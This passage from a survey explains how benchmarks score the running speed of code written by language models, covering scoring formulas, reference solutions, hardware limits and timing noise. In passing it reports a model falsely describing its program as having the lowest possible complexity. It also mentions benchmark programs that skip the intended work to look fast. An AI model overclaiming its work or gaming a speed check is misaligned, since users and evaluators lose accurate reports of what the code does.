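Suppose the limit is 2 seconds and the reference takes 1 second. A program that takes 1.5 seconds scores 0.5, and one that takes 0.8 seconds scores 1.2. Any program that reaches the limit scores 0. Its full running time is unknown, but the formula does not require it. If the harness, the software that runs the tests, had recorded the time as 2 seconds, an endless loop would have looked only half as fast as the reference.

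A program's overall score is a weighted average of its scores on the levels, but any wrong answer makes it 0. In a problem about Fibonacci numbers, where each number is the sum of the two before it, the levels separate several algorithms. A program that computes the sequence one number at a time passes the level with inputs up to 30. The level with inputs up to 9,000 requires a method that takes about log n steps, and the level with inputs up to 10,000 separates two such methods by their constant factors.

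The score for a model, eff@k, is the expected value of the highest score among k samples. To estimate it, Qiu and colleagues draw n samples, sort their scores from lowest to highest as e₍₁₎, …, e₍ₙ₎, and calculate

eff@k = Σ C(r − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k) × e₍ᵣ₎, for r from k to n,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The score e₍ᵣ₎ is the highest in a group of k when the other k − 1 members all come from the r − 1 scores below it. The formula therefore gives the average of the highest score over every possible group of k.

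For example, suppose four samples score 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. They form six pairs. The highest score is 0.2 in one pair, 0.5 in two and 0.9 in three, so eff@2 is (0.2 + 1.0 + 2.7)/6 = 0.65. The ordinary average, eff@1, is 0.4. Averaging over all six pairs gives an estimate that varies less than one from a single random pair.

A human expert wrote the reference solutions, usually trying several versions of each and keeping the fastest. Measured against them, HumanEval's own solutions score only 0.455. For example, to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, the expert replaced a cubic method with a quadratic one. Even the quadratic method is not optimal in theory, since algorithms whose running time grows slightly more slowly have been known since 2014. A score of 1 therefore means that a program matched a strong human programmer's solution, which may not be optimal.

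Although GPT-4 solved 83% of the problems in 2024, it scored 0.454 with greedy decoding, almost the same as HumanEval's own solutions. None of the 30 models reached 0.5 with a single program. Sampling more programs per problem changed both the scores and the ranking.

| Model | eff@1 | eff@10 | eff@100 | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 0.438 | 0.526 | 0.575 | 0.747 | 0.880 |
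| ChatGPT | 0.374 | 0.557 | 0.690 | 0.673 | 0.937 |
| Code Llama 13B Python | 0.204 | 0.487 | 0.714 | 0.372 | 0.899 |

Llama 3 70B's typical program was more than twice as good as Code Llama 13B's, but Code Llama 13B did better with a hundred samples, probably because its programs varied more. Part of its improvement came from solving more problems. Dividing eff@k by pass@k removes that part by giving the average best score when at least one sample is correct. For Code Llama 13B, this average rises from 0.55 to 0.79, so its best correct programs also became much faster.

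Extra samples helped less when the problem needed a better algorithm. On 20 problems of this kind, ChatGPT's eff@100 was only 0.483, even though it solved 95% of them. Sampling seems to be better at finding different ways to write an algorithm than at finding an algorithm the model rarely uses.

Newer models solve nearly all of these problems, but their typical programs are still much less efficient than the expert's. In *EffiPair*, Hajizadeh and Jana (2026) tested four models on ENAMEL, and each solved at least 90% of the problems. For the "best of five" column, they drew five samples, kept the fastest correct one and measured it again. The last column shows results for a method that gives the model feedback on its programs' speed.

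| Model | Greedy decoding | One sample | Best of five | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

The greedy programs were slower than the sampled ones for every model, as one would expect if the most likely code is often slow. But some of the gap may come from the prompts. The paper describes the samples as independent draws from one prompt, yet its worked example labels three of them "naive", "medium" and "fast", which could mean the model was given different instructions for each. Taking the best of five samples instead of a single one adds 0.06 to 0.07, as one would expect from sampling alone.

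### Changing the prompt, the effort and the training

The programs a model is likely to write depend heavily on the prompt. In January 2025 a data scientist asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a program that would take a list of a million random whole numbers between 1 and 100,000 and find the difference between the smallest and largest numbers whose digits add up to 30. The first program took 657 milliseconds. The data scientist then replied "write better code" four times. In a second conversation, the data scientist required "fully optimized" code from the start and explained what that meant.

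| Program | Speedup, "write better code" | Speedup, explicit instructions |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 1 | 59 |
| After one more request | 2.7 | 9.1 (wrong answers) |
| After two | 5.1 (after manual fixes) | 65 (wrong answers) |
| After three | 4.1 | 100 (wrong answers) |
| After four | about 100 | 95 |

Given a clearer prompt, the model's first attempt was a program 59 times as fast as its original answer. Repeated requests also produced faster code, but speed did not improve steadily. By the fourth reply, the first conversation had produced a large program with unrequested extras such as performance logging. In the second, three versions added up the digits incorrectly, and the last request was to fix this. One conversation of each kind on one task is weak evidence about how often such prompts help, but it does show that the first answer was far from the model's best.

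Before the last request, Claude described its code as having the lowest time complexity possible for the problem. A program could still skip most of the list by stopping once it has seen both 3,999 and 99,930, the smallest and largest numbers in the range whose digits add up to 30. On average, that happens after about 150,000 of the million numbers. If either number is missing, the program reads to the end and still gives the right answer. None of the programs in the trial stopped early in this way.

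Reasoning effort, the amount of text a model generates to work through a problem before answering, also changes the result, but more effort does not always improve it. *EffiBench-X* (2025) compared two versions of a small model, Phi-4-Reasoning and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, and found that the second did worse. The harness could not find any properly marked code in 52% of the second version's responses, compared with 31% for the first. This happened in under 0.2% of responses from two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The poor result therefore came more from badly formed answers than from slow programs.

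Measurements of speed can guide a model towards faster code. In Hajizadeh and Jana's feedback method, the software samples three programs from the model and takes the fastest correct one. It then looks for a slower correct program with a similar structure, shows the model both programs with a summary of where each spent its time, and prompts it for an improvement. It repeats this once and keeps the fastest correct program found at any stage.

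One example task was to count the attendance records of a given length with fewer than two absences and no three late days in a row. One sample tried every possible record and exceeded the time limit. The other two updated six running totals for each day, and the faster took 900 milliseconds. After one round of feedback it took 562 milliseconds, and after a second it took 100, mainly because six separate variables replaced the lists.

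The final program was faster than 14 of 16 reference solutions, so even after this improvement it was not clearly the best known. A better algorithm also exists for long records. Each day's six totals are fixed sums of the previous day's, so a program can reach day n in about log n steps by repeatedly squaring a 6 × 6 matrix. The program kept the day-by-day method through both rounds of feedback, perhaps because both programs being compared already used it.

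Gee and colleagues used a model's own programs to train it to write faster ones. They sampled 100 programs for each of several hundred simple Python problems, ran every program at least 50 times, and paired quick programs with slow ones. They then trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the quick program in each pair relative to the slow one. The method assumes that the model can already write efficient programs and only needs to do so more often.

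Running times fell by up to 6% on problems like those in training and by up to 3% on HumanEval. These gains are small, partly because the models' usual programs already had low complexity. Training the models to imitate only the fastest quarter of their samples generally made their programs slower. This training reinforced habits such as adding function calls and tests that nobody had asked for.

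Many of these techniques use several times as much computing as a single answer, so comparing them with a single answer would be unfair. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve the readability, security or speed of generated code, then re-ran ten techniques on four models, allowing each technique 4, 8 or 16 calls to the model. Kadam compared them with best-of-n sampling, which uses all the calls to generate separate samples and keeps the one that ranks highest. The ranking relied mainly on a static analyser, which checks code for faults without running it.

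On measures that the ranking did not use, best-of-n sampling did at least as well as special prompts, planning and self-review in nearly every comparison. Kadam then compared 66 published techniques on one model, Gemma 4 31B. On average score, 51 beat a single answer, but only one clearly beat best-of-n sampling on the quality it was meant to improve, and 22 did clearly worse. With 95% intervals, one or two of the 66 would come out ahead by chance even if none was better. Much of these techniques' reported benefit therefore probably comes from the extra attempts.

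Hajizadeh and Jana's method beat the best of five samples with the same number of model calls, but it used more tokens because its feedback prompts are longer. For DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash, the three initial samples took about 2,200 tokens per problem, so five would take about 3,700. The complete method took 5,200, about as many as seven samples would have taken.

### Search systems

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) takes the cycle of writing and measuring much further. A person supplies a starting program and code that scores new versions. Language models propose changes, and the system runs and scores each result, then adds the better programs to a pool of examples for later prompts. It also keeps some varied programs that are not the current best, so the search does not depend on a single approach.

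AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs when applied recursively. It also sped up by 23% a kernel that Google used to train its Gemini models.

Independent sampling can't match this kind of search, in which each new attempt builds on earlier successes. Suppose a program can benefit from five improvements, and each has a 1% chance of appearing in a sample. The chance that all five appear in one sample is 1 in 10 billion. If the system keeps each improvement as it finds it, it needs about 100 attempts for each, or 500 in total. This works only if every improvement makes the program measurably faster on its own. When two changes help only in combination, a search that keeps only faster programs has to find both at once.

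A model used inside a search system can therefore produce a program that it would almost never produce when sampled directly. As with AlphaDev's sorting routines, though, the result is only the best program found so far.

### Whether "capable of" has a fixed meaning

A critic could object that there is no definite best program a model can write, because more computation always finds better ones. ChatGPT's score on ENAMEL was still rising between 10 and 100 samples, and feedback or search can raise a model's score further. With unlimited samples, even a random token generator would eventually write every program the model can, so it would count as equally capable.

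Specifying the number of samples answers most of this objection. With a given prompt and selection method, five samples from GPT-5.6 Luna have a definite expected score, which Hajizadeh and Jana estimated at 0.72 on ENAMEL. The random device would score almost exactly zero with the same number of samples. The evaluator can then compare the model's single-answer score, 0.64, with its five-sample score.

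The budget has to cover checking the programs as well as writing them. Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto Optimal Code Generation*, drew many samples for contest problems and compared ways of finding a correct one. They could check about three programs a second when they ran all the tests, so a thousand would take more than five minutes. When they used ten tests to remove obvious failures and a small language model to rank the rest, they could check about 66 a second, but the share of problems for which they picked a correct program fell from 20.7% to 18.1%. Finding the fastest program takes even more work, because each candidate has to run on large inputs, usually several times.

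The choice of budget can still change which model ranks higher. Llama 3 70B was better than Code Llama 13B with one or ten samples but worse with a hundred, and none of these sample counts is the natural one to use. The evaluator also has to specify the method, since five independent samples and three samples with two rounds of feedback give different results. Requiring the best possible use of a budget would bring back the original problem, because the evaluator would have to search over methods instead of programs.

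A model may also be able to write a fast program without being able to identify it. A model that produces a fast program in 1% of its samples can't time the candidates when it gives a single answer, and it may misjudge which version is faster, as GPT-5 mini did with the two programs for the greatest common divisor. If finding the fast version takes 299 samples and a timing harness, the model usually can't supply it without the harness. The typical sample therefore matters more than the best one to someone who asks once and runs the result.

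## Scoring against a reference solution or a hardware limit

For most tasks, nobody knows how fast the best possible program would be, so benchmarks compare a program's running time with a substitute. The substitute may be a person's program, a collection of people's programs, the fastest program that any tested model wrote, or the shortest time the hardware allows.

Suppose an original program takes 100 ms. People have submitted programs for the same task that take between 60 and 260 ms, the fastest program from a group of tested models takes 70 ms, and the hardware cannot do the work in less than 50 ms. A code model writes a program that takes 75 ms. The table gives its score on each measure.

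| Yardstick | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original program (speedup) | 100/75 | 1.33 |
| Fastest human program, ratio of times | 75/60 | 1.25 (lower is better) |
| Fastest human program, capped at 1 | 60/75 | 0.80 |
| Range of human programs | (260 − 75)/(260 − 60) | 0.93 |
| Share closed of the gap between the original and the fastest human program | (100 − 75)/(100 − 60) | 0.63 |
| Fastest program by any tested model | 75/70 | 1.07 (lower is better) |
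| Hardware limit | (100 − 50)/((75 − 50) + (100 − 50)) | 0.67 |

The same program looks nearly perfect in the fourth and sixth rows and mediocre in the fifth. A reader who sees only one of these scores therefore needs to know what the program was measured against.

### The fastest human solution

*EffiBench* (Huang, Qing and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark of this kind, used 1,000 LeetCode problems and took the top-starred solution on the site's discussion forum as the reference for each. It divided the running time of the model's program by that of the reference. GPT-4's programs took 3.12 times as long as the references on average. Readers award the stars and may value a clear explanation more than speed, so a faster human solution could easily have existed. The average also covered only correct programs, which favoured weak models that solved only the easy problems.

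*EffiBench-X* changed both of these things. Its 623 problems come from recent programming contests, and the time reference is the fastest accepted program its researchers found for each problem and language. If the human program takes T_H and the model's takes T_L, the score is

min(T_H / T_L, 1),

or 0 if the model's program fails any test. A model's overall score is the average over all problems.

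Qwen3 32B had the best overall score, 62.2%, which the paper describes as about 62% of human efficiency. But the score is an average that includes a zero for every problem the model failed. Dividing it by the share of problems solved gives the average for correct programs alone.

| Model | Problems solved | Time score | Time score per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 70.4% | 62.2% | 88% |
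| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.8% | 61.3% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.4% | 47.8% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 43.6% | 24.5% | 56% |

Most of Qwen3 32B's shortfall came from wrong answers, and its correct programs were usually close to the human ones in speed. Of the four models, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the most problems but wrote much slower programs. The last column still isn't a perfectly fair comparison, because each model solved a different set of problems.

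The cap at 1 stops a few extremely fast programs from dominating the average, but it also gives a program that beats the reference the same score as one that only matches it. If a model's program is half as fast as the human's on one problem and twice as fast on another, it scores 0.5 and 1, an average of 0.75. An evaluator who wants to know whether the human solution is the best needs the scores above 1 that the cap removes.

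*EffiBench-X* also uses a separate reference for peak memory, which may not be the fastest program. In the earlier example of checking a list for duplicates, the hash-table program would be the reference for time and the all-pairs program the reference for memory, so no program could score 100% on both.

When the researchers had no human reference solution in a particular language, they asked a language model, o3-mini, to translate one from another language without improving or worsening the algorithm. A literal translation from Python into C++ is probably slower than what a C++ expert would write, which would make the models' C++ programs look better than they are.

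### A position among human submissions

Du, Luu and colleagues (2024), in *Mercury*, compared each program with a range of human submissions instead of a single one. They collected an average of 18.4 submissions for each of 256 LeetCode problems. Their score, Beyond, is

(slowest − t) / (slowest − fastest),

where t is the running time of the model's program. Programs slower than the whole range score 0, as do incorrect ones, and programs faster than the whole range score 1.

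This score measures where a program's running time falls between those of the fastest and slowest collected solutions. Du and colleagues call it a percentile and describe a program that scored 86.18% as faster than 86.18% of the collected solutions, but the formula doesn't count how many solutions a program beats. Suppose five submissions take 60, 65, 70, 74 and 260 ms. A program that takes 75 ms scores 0.93, even though four of the five are faster. Without the 260 ms submission, the same program would score 0.

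A single very slow submission can therefore give almost every model a high score. Some problems may have only two submissions, the minimum the researchers required. The benchmark is still in use. *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026) cites its model's strong results on it as evidence that the model's code is competitive in running time.

### The share of an expert's improvement

If a model makes a program 1.33 times as fast, it may have found nearly all of the available improvement or only a little of it. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PerfCodeBench*, tried to distinguish these cases. Each of their 1,854 tasks comes with a slow baseline program and a faster reference, and the score for a correct program is

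(T_base − T_model) / (T_base − T_ref),

limited to the range from 0 to 1. With a baseline of 100 ms, a program that takes 75 ms scores 0.96 if the reference takes 74 ms, but only 0.28 if the reference takes 10 ms.

The score becomes unstable when the baseline and reference run times are close. If they are 100 and 98 ms, an error of 1 ms in timing the model's program changes its score by 0.5. Jing and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only tasks where the reference was faster than the baseline and removing those with unstable timings.

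The tasks come from areas such as data processing, compression and GPU programming, where speed often depends on hardware details. Of the 20 models tested, GPT-5.4 wrote correct programs most often, while GPT-5 came closest to the reference solutions.

| Model | Correct programs | Matched or beat the reference | Average share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.3% | 51.8% | 66.3% |
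| GPT-5 | 61.8% | 61.6% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.6% | 43.2% | 65.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3.9% | 52.1% | 62.1% |

The last two columns cover only what the paper calls comparable tasks. The formula gives an incorrect program a score of 0, so Kimi K2.6 could not have averaged more than 3.9% over all 1,854 tasks. Its 62.1% must therefore leave out most of its failures. Someone choosing a model would also need to look at the share of correct programs.

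GPU tasks were much harder. GPT-5.4's programs were correct on 82% of the tasks for ordinary processors but only 2.4% of the GPU tasks, where it closed none of the gap. Of six leading models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro did best on GPUs, with 18.4% correct and 12% of the gap closed. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

GPT-5 reached the reference on more than half of the comparable tasks, which suggests that many references were good but not exceptional programs. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote some of the baselines and references for the benchmark instead of taking them from a single existing project. A reference from a heavily tuned library would probably be harder to match.

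### How good the references are

For *DSEffi-Bench* (2026), two of the researchers, each with more than five years of experience in data science, wrote reference solutions for 1,000 problems drawn from efficiency questions on the programming site Stack Overflow. They reproduced the existing answer for only 17.5% of the problems, refined its approach for 32.2%, and used a fundamentally different approach for 50.3%. When the two wrote different solutions, they kept the more efficient one or combined the best parts of both. These figures don't measure how much time each change saved, but they suggest that a benchmark that copies accepted answers will often have references that an expert could improve.

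Some reference solutions that benchmarks present as fast are no faster than ordinary ones. *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (Le, Xu et al., 2026) examined 1,538 tasks from the benchmarks EffiBench, Mercury, ENAMEL and EvalPerf, each with an ordinary solution and a supposedly faster one. Over 30 runs of each solution on the benchmark's own tests, the supposedly faster one was significantly faster in only 94 tasks (6.1%).

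They then inspected 308 of the remaining pairs by hand. In 99, the faster version contained no meaningful improvement; one from Mercury only reordered some conditions. In the other 209, the change should have saved time, but the test inputs did not show the difference.

The 6.1% mostly reflects EffiBench, which supplied 1,000 of the tasks and whose supposedly faster versions came from GPT-3.5 Turbo. It is weak evidence against references optimised by a human expert, such as ENAMEL's. It also shows that a model can match a reference because the reference is ordinary or the tests are too easy. Le and colleagues cite a comparison on 298 LeetCode problems in which the reference programs averaged 74.16 ms and DeepSeek-V3's averaged 75.64 ms. This 2% gap could mean that the model writes excellent code or that the tests barely distinguish good code from bad.

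### A reference with the wrong setting

A reference can also be slow because of how the evaluator runs it. KernelBench has 250 problems in which a model rewrites code for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, as a faster GPU kernel. The usual score is the speedup over PyTorch. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard set-up ran PyTorch in full 32-bit precision, with a common setting, TF32, switched off.

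With TF32 on, recent Nvidia GPUs round the inputs of matrix multiplications to a less precise format so they can use Tensor Cores, special circuits that do this work up to eight times as fast. A generated kernel that uses TF32 can appear to beat PyTorch easily, even if it calls the same Nvidia library as PyTorch. Any PyTorch user could get that speed by changing one line of code.

Zhang and colleagues averaged the speedups with a geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers together and takes the nth root. Speedups of 2 and 0.5 average to 1 this way, whereas their ordinary average is 1.25. On the group of problems that combine several operations, GPT-5.5's kernels had an average speedup of 1.67. After the researchers switched on TF32 for PyTorch, the average fell to 0.88, because the reference became about 1.9 times as fast while the kernels stayed the same.

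GPT-5.5's average across all the problems fell from 1.43 to 0.88 when the researchers also added stricter correctness tests. None of the seven models reached an average of 1. GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on 53% of the problems, but its slower kernels on the others brought the average down.

The new reference can be too demanding, because a kernel that does its arithmetic in full 32-bit precision is now compared with a version of PyTorch that gives slightly less precise results. Requiring the same precision from both would be fairer. Zhang and colleagues came closer to this in a further test, which used a 16-bit format for which PyTorch already uses Tensor Cores by default. GPT-5.5 achieved a speedup of 1.63 on the problems that combine several operations, so it could write kernels that were faster than PyTorch even when PyTorch used Tensor Cores.

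Even with TF32, PyTorch was not at its fastest, because the researchers ran it in its default mode, which carries out each operation separately. PyTorch also has a compiler that can combine operations automatically, and the researchers expected that using compiled PyTorch as the reference would have widened the gap on the larger problems.

### The best program in the pool

Rua and colleagues used no human-written reference solutions in PerfArena because they could not find ones that covered all their problems in every language. Many of the published human programs for their longer tasks were also tuned for particular processors and would not run unchanged on their computer.

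The researchers asked 13 models for one program per problem in each of seven languages: C++, C#, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python and TypeScript. The problems were 99 from LeetCode and ten longer programs, and 9,455 of the 9,919 attempts were correct. The researchers chose the LeetCode problems from a set of 1,973, favouring those where slow human submissions took many times as long as fast ones. Differences between models are therefore probably larger on these problems than on ordinary ones.

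The ranking compares models in pairs. For each problem and language that both models solved, the one with the faster program wins. If the difference is within measurement noise (1.7% for the LeetCode problems), each model gets half a win. For example, if three programs take 100, 101 and 150 ms, the first two tie and both beat the third. A model is not compared on problems it fails, so failures affect only its pass rate.

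Rua and colleagues then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from pairwise results. It gives each competitor a strength, and the probability that A beats B is

s_A / (s_A + s_B).

If model A's strength is 3 and model B's is 1, A beats B 75% of the time. A model's published win probability is its average chance of beating each of the other models.

Duels show how often a model wins but not by how much. To measure the margin, the researchers divided each program's running time by that of the fastest correct program any of the 13 models wrote for the same problem in the same language. Each model's score is the geometric mean of these ratios. A score of 1.2 means that a model's programs took 20% longer on average than the fastest ones.

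| Model | LeetCode: correct | Win probability | Ratio to the fastest | Longer programs: correct | Win probability | Ratio to the fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.7% | 62% | 1.73 | 100% | 72% | 1.52 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.0% | 58% | 1.97 | 97.1% | 63% | 1.76 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.8% | 51% | 1.94 | 92.9% | 57% | 2.14 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.5% | 47% | 1.90 | 34.3% | 31% | 5.02 |
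| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 97.4% | 43% | 2.37 | 64.3% | 39% | 2.50 |
| Grok 4.6 | 98.4% | 39% | 2.72 | 90.0% | 45% | 2.82 |

GPT-6 Astra was the only model that no other model significantly beat on running time, energy or peak memory in either set of problems. But its LeetCode programs still took 1.73 times as long on average as the fastest in the pool, and it usually did not write the best program in the study.

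Some of that gap would exist even if all the models were equally good. Suppose every program had an even chance of taking one or two seconds. With 13 programs for each problem, at least one would almost always take one second and become the reference, so each model's ratio would average about 1.41. The ratio of 1.73 shows that faster programs existed and that current models could write them, but it doesn't measure how far GPT-6 Astra trails a stronger rival. Each of the 13 models, including the weakest, contributed some of the best programs.

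Averages over different sets of problems can also mislead. GPT-5.4 mini had the second-best ratio on LeetCode, 1.90, but came ninth by win probability. Its ratio excludes the 27% of hard problems that it failed, and hard problems may have larger gaps to the fastest program. The ratios suggest that its programs take about 10% longer than those of GPT-6 Astra, which had a ratio of 1.73, but they took 23% longer on the problems that both models solved.

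Pass rate did not reliably predict speed. Twelve of the 13 models solved more than 90% of the LeetCode tasks. Grok 4.6 solved 98.4%, but its correct programs took 1.61 times as long as GPT-6 Astra's on the tasks both solved. Across the models, pass rate and win probability had a correlation of 0.59, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With only 13 models, a moderate link is still quite possible. Kadam found a similar pattern in another set of 13 current models, where more capable models wrote more secure and maintainable code but not more efficient code.

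The fastest model also depended on the language. Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first for LeetCode problems in Python and PHP, and GPT-6 Astra ranked first in the other five languages. Gemini 3.8 Flash ranked second in C++ but tenth in Python. The models did not differ clearly in peak memory on LeetCode, possibly because the software that runs each language uses most of the memory in such small tasks. A correct LeetCode program from Claude Fable 5.1 cost 2.6 times as much as one from GPT-6 Astra but was not faster.

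Rua and colleagues warn that a ratio of 1 marks the best program from the models they evaluated, not the best known program. In the example at the start of this section, the best program in the pool takes 70 ms, but a person has written one that takes 60 ms. The researchers have kept their set of fastest programs fixed since November 2026, so a later model could score below 1.

A pool also needs checking, because a single program that skips the intended work would become the reference and make every program that does the work look slow. The researchers removed the invalid programs they found. They also note that LeetCode's problems and many of its fastest solutions are public, so a model may have memorised a fast program. Its score on a new problem could be worse.

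### The shortest time the hardware allows

All the measures so far depend on a person or model having written a good program. *SOL-ExecBench*, by Lin, Modi and colleagues at Nvidia (2026), uses the speed of the hardware instead. They took 235 kernel problems from 124 AI models. For each problem, they calculated the shortest time in which Nvidia's B200 GPU could do the work, which they call the speed of light, or SOL.

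A kernel has to do arithmetic and move data to and from the GPU's memory. Both take time, but a GPU can do them simultaneously, so the limit is the larger of the two times:

T_SOL = max(operations / peak operations per second, bytes moved / peak bytes per second).

One example multiplies two matrices and adds a third to the result. An ideal kernel would move about 126 MB of data and do about 54 billion operations, or 427 per byte. The B200 can move 8 TB a second, so moving the data takes about 0.016 ms. The arithmetic takes 0.06 ms, so the kernel can't run faster than that. The calculation assumes that the kernel keeps the result of the multiplication on the chip until it has done the addition, since sending it to memory and back would take extra time.

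The score compares the kernel's time T_k with this limit and with the time T_b of a baseline program:

S = (T_b − T_SOL) / ((T_k − T_SOL) + (T_b − T_SOL)).

A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, one that reaches the hardware limit scores 1, and an incorrect one scores 0. With a limit of 50 and a baseline of 100, the formula simplifies to 50/T_k.

| Kernel time | Speedup over the baseline | Score |
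|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 75 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 60 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 2 | 1.00 |

The same reduction raises the score more near the limit. Going from 100 to 75 adds 0.17, and going from 75 to 50 adds 0.33.

The same speedup can get different scores depending on the hardware limit. A kernel that cuts the time from 100 to 50 has a speedup of 2 in either case, but it scores 1 if the limit is 50 and 0.69 if the limit is 10, because it then still takes five times as long as the limit.

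Lin and colleagues ran a system of AI agents that wrote and improved kernels for all 235 problems. They compared each kernel's speedup over PyTorch with its distance from the limit, T_k/T_SOL, and found a correlation of only 0.10 on logarithmic scales. Speedup depends heavily on how slow the PyTorch version was. Suppose the limit is 50 units of time. If PyTorch takes 6,000 and the kernel takes 600, the speedup is 10, but the kernel takes 12 times as long as the limit. If PyTorch takes 60 and the kernel takes 55, the speedup is only 1.09, but the kernel takes just 10% longer than the limit.

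The researchers also compared their score with the share of the gap between PyTorch and the limit that each kernel had closed. The correlation was 0.98 for their score and 0.81 for speedup. The 0.98 is not independent support for the score, however. When PyTorch is the baseline and h is the share of the gap closed, the formula reduces to

S = 1 / (2 − h),

so the score is just another way of writing h. The correlation falls short of 1 only because the relationship is a curve and not a straight line. The more useful finding is that speedup gives a less reliable picture. With a limit of 50, a kernel that cuts the time from 75 to 50 and one that cuts it from 600 to 400 both have a speedup of 1.5, but the first has closed the whole gap and the second only 36% of it.

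The agents' median score was 0.732, so the median kernel had closed about 63% of the gap. Lin and colleagues plan to use the agents' best kernels as the baselines in future. A kernel that scores 0.732 today would score 0.5 if it became the baseline for its problem, even though neither it nor the hardware limit had changed. Kernels from different releases of the benchmark can therefore be compared directly by their distance from the limit, but not by their scores.

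### What the hardware limit assumes

A kernel that reached a correctly calculated limit would be optimal among all programs that do the same operations on the same GPU. This is a much stronger result than beating a human or a pool of models, and proving it does not require examining the other programs. But the limit is calculated from the operations in the given PyTorch program, and a different algorithm may need fewer.

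Suppose a PyTorch program multiplies two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, A and B, and then multiplies the result by a list of 1,000 numbers, x. Computing AB takes a billion multiplications, and applying the result to x takes a million more. Computing Bx first and then multiplying A by that gives the same answer, apart from rounding, with two million multiplications, about 500 times fewer. A limit based on the original order would be far too high, and a good kernel could beat it.

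The limit also depends on the sizes of the inputs but not their values. If most of the numbers in a matrix are always zero, a kernel can skip the multiplications that involve them, but the limit still includes those multiplications. Zhang and colleagues found three extreme cases in KernelBench in which the PyTorch code returns zero for every input, so a correct program can skip all of the original arithmetic.

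The limit can also be too low for any real kernel to reach. GPUs slow down when they get too hot or draw too much power, but the formula assumes peak speed throughout. A kernel that takes 10% longer than the limit may already be the fastest one possible, so a score below 1 is not evidence that a better kernel exists.

Lin and colleagues call for an audit whenever a kernel runs faster than its calculated limit. The explanation may be cheating, an error in the limit, or a better algorithm, so a person has to read the code to tell which.

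This kind of limit suits GPU kernels because the input sizes largely determine how much arithmetic the given computation needs. It would be much less useful for the earlier task of testing whether a number is prime. The limit for a program that tries every divisor up to n − 2 would be far higher than the time taken by a program that stops at √n. To calculate a limit that covered both programs, an evaluator would need a lower bound that holds for every possible prime test.

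## Timing programs: inputs, noise and machines

Almost every score in the previous section is calculated from running times, so any timing error carries over into the score. To compare two programs, an evaluator chooses inputs, lets the software warm up, runs both programs several times, summarises the times and decides whether the difference is real. A poor choice at any of these steps can make the slower program look faster.

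### Inputs that separate fast programs from slow ones

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Models for Efficient Code Generation*, measured how often correctness tests are too light to compare speed. They started with 563 Python tasks from HumanEval and a similar collection, MBPP. They sampled programs from 21 open models, obtained at least ten correct ones for 342 of the tasks, and ran these on the heaviest inputs from an existing set of thorough correctness tests. Every program executed more than 10,000 machine instructions, about as many as it takes to print "hello world", in only 204 tasks. The programs fell into at least four distinct levels of speed in only 25 of those 204.

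Testing on larger numbers does not always show which program is faster. About 83% of whole numbers have a prime factor of 19 or less, so the prime test that searches up to √n and the one that searches up to n − 2 both finish early on them, as they did on 255,379. The inputs that separate the two programs are large primes, which are rare among random numbers.

Liu and colleagues therefore had a language model write an input generator for each task. The generator takes a number called the scale and returns harder inputs as the scale grows. For the prime task, it counts down from the scale until it reaches a prime. The harness keeps doubling the scale until one of the correct programs hits a limit of 20 seconds or 16 GB of memory. With these inputs, 121 tasks met the requirements instead of 25, and those 121 became the benchmark EvalPerf.

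EvalPerf then sorts the correct programs for each task from slowest to fastest by the number of instructions they execute, and starts a new group whenever a program executes at least 20% fewer instructions than the one before it. The required gap is wider for short runs, about 30% at a million instructions. The slowest program in each group becomes a reference, and a new program's score depends on the fastest reference it beats. The table shows an invented task.

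| Group | Share of programs | Instructions of the group's reference | Score for beating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest | 10% | 10 billion | 10% |
| Second slowest | 50% | 1 billion | 60% |
| Second fastest | 30% | 100 million | 90% |
| Fastest | 10% | 20 million | 100% |

A program that executes 150 million instructions scores 60%, and one that executes 90 million scores 90%. Grouping prevents tiny differences from changing the score, but it also hides large differences among the fastest programs. A program that executes 19 million instructions and one that executes a million both score 100%, so a perfect score only means that a program beat the slowest program in the fastest group.

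### Inputs that are slow for one program

Some inputs make a particular program slow because of their order or values rather than their size, such as a sorted list given to a quicksort that pivots on the first item. *Synthesizing Performance Constraints for Evaluating and Improving Code Efficiency* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents WEDGE, a tool for finding such inputs. WEDGE runs a program on existing tests and picks two similar inputs, one much slower than the other. A language model compares how often each line ran on the two inputs and writes conditions that describe the slow case, such as "the list is in descending order". WEDGE adds these conditions to the program as extra branches. A fuzzer, which repeatedly alters inputs and favours those that reach new branches, then runs for an hour to find slow inputs.

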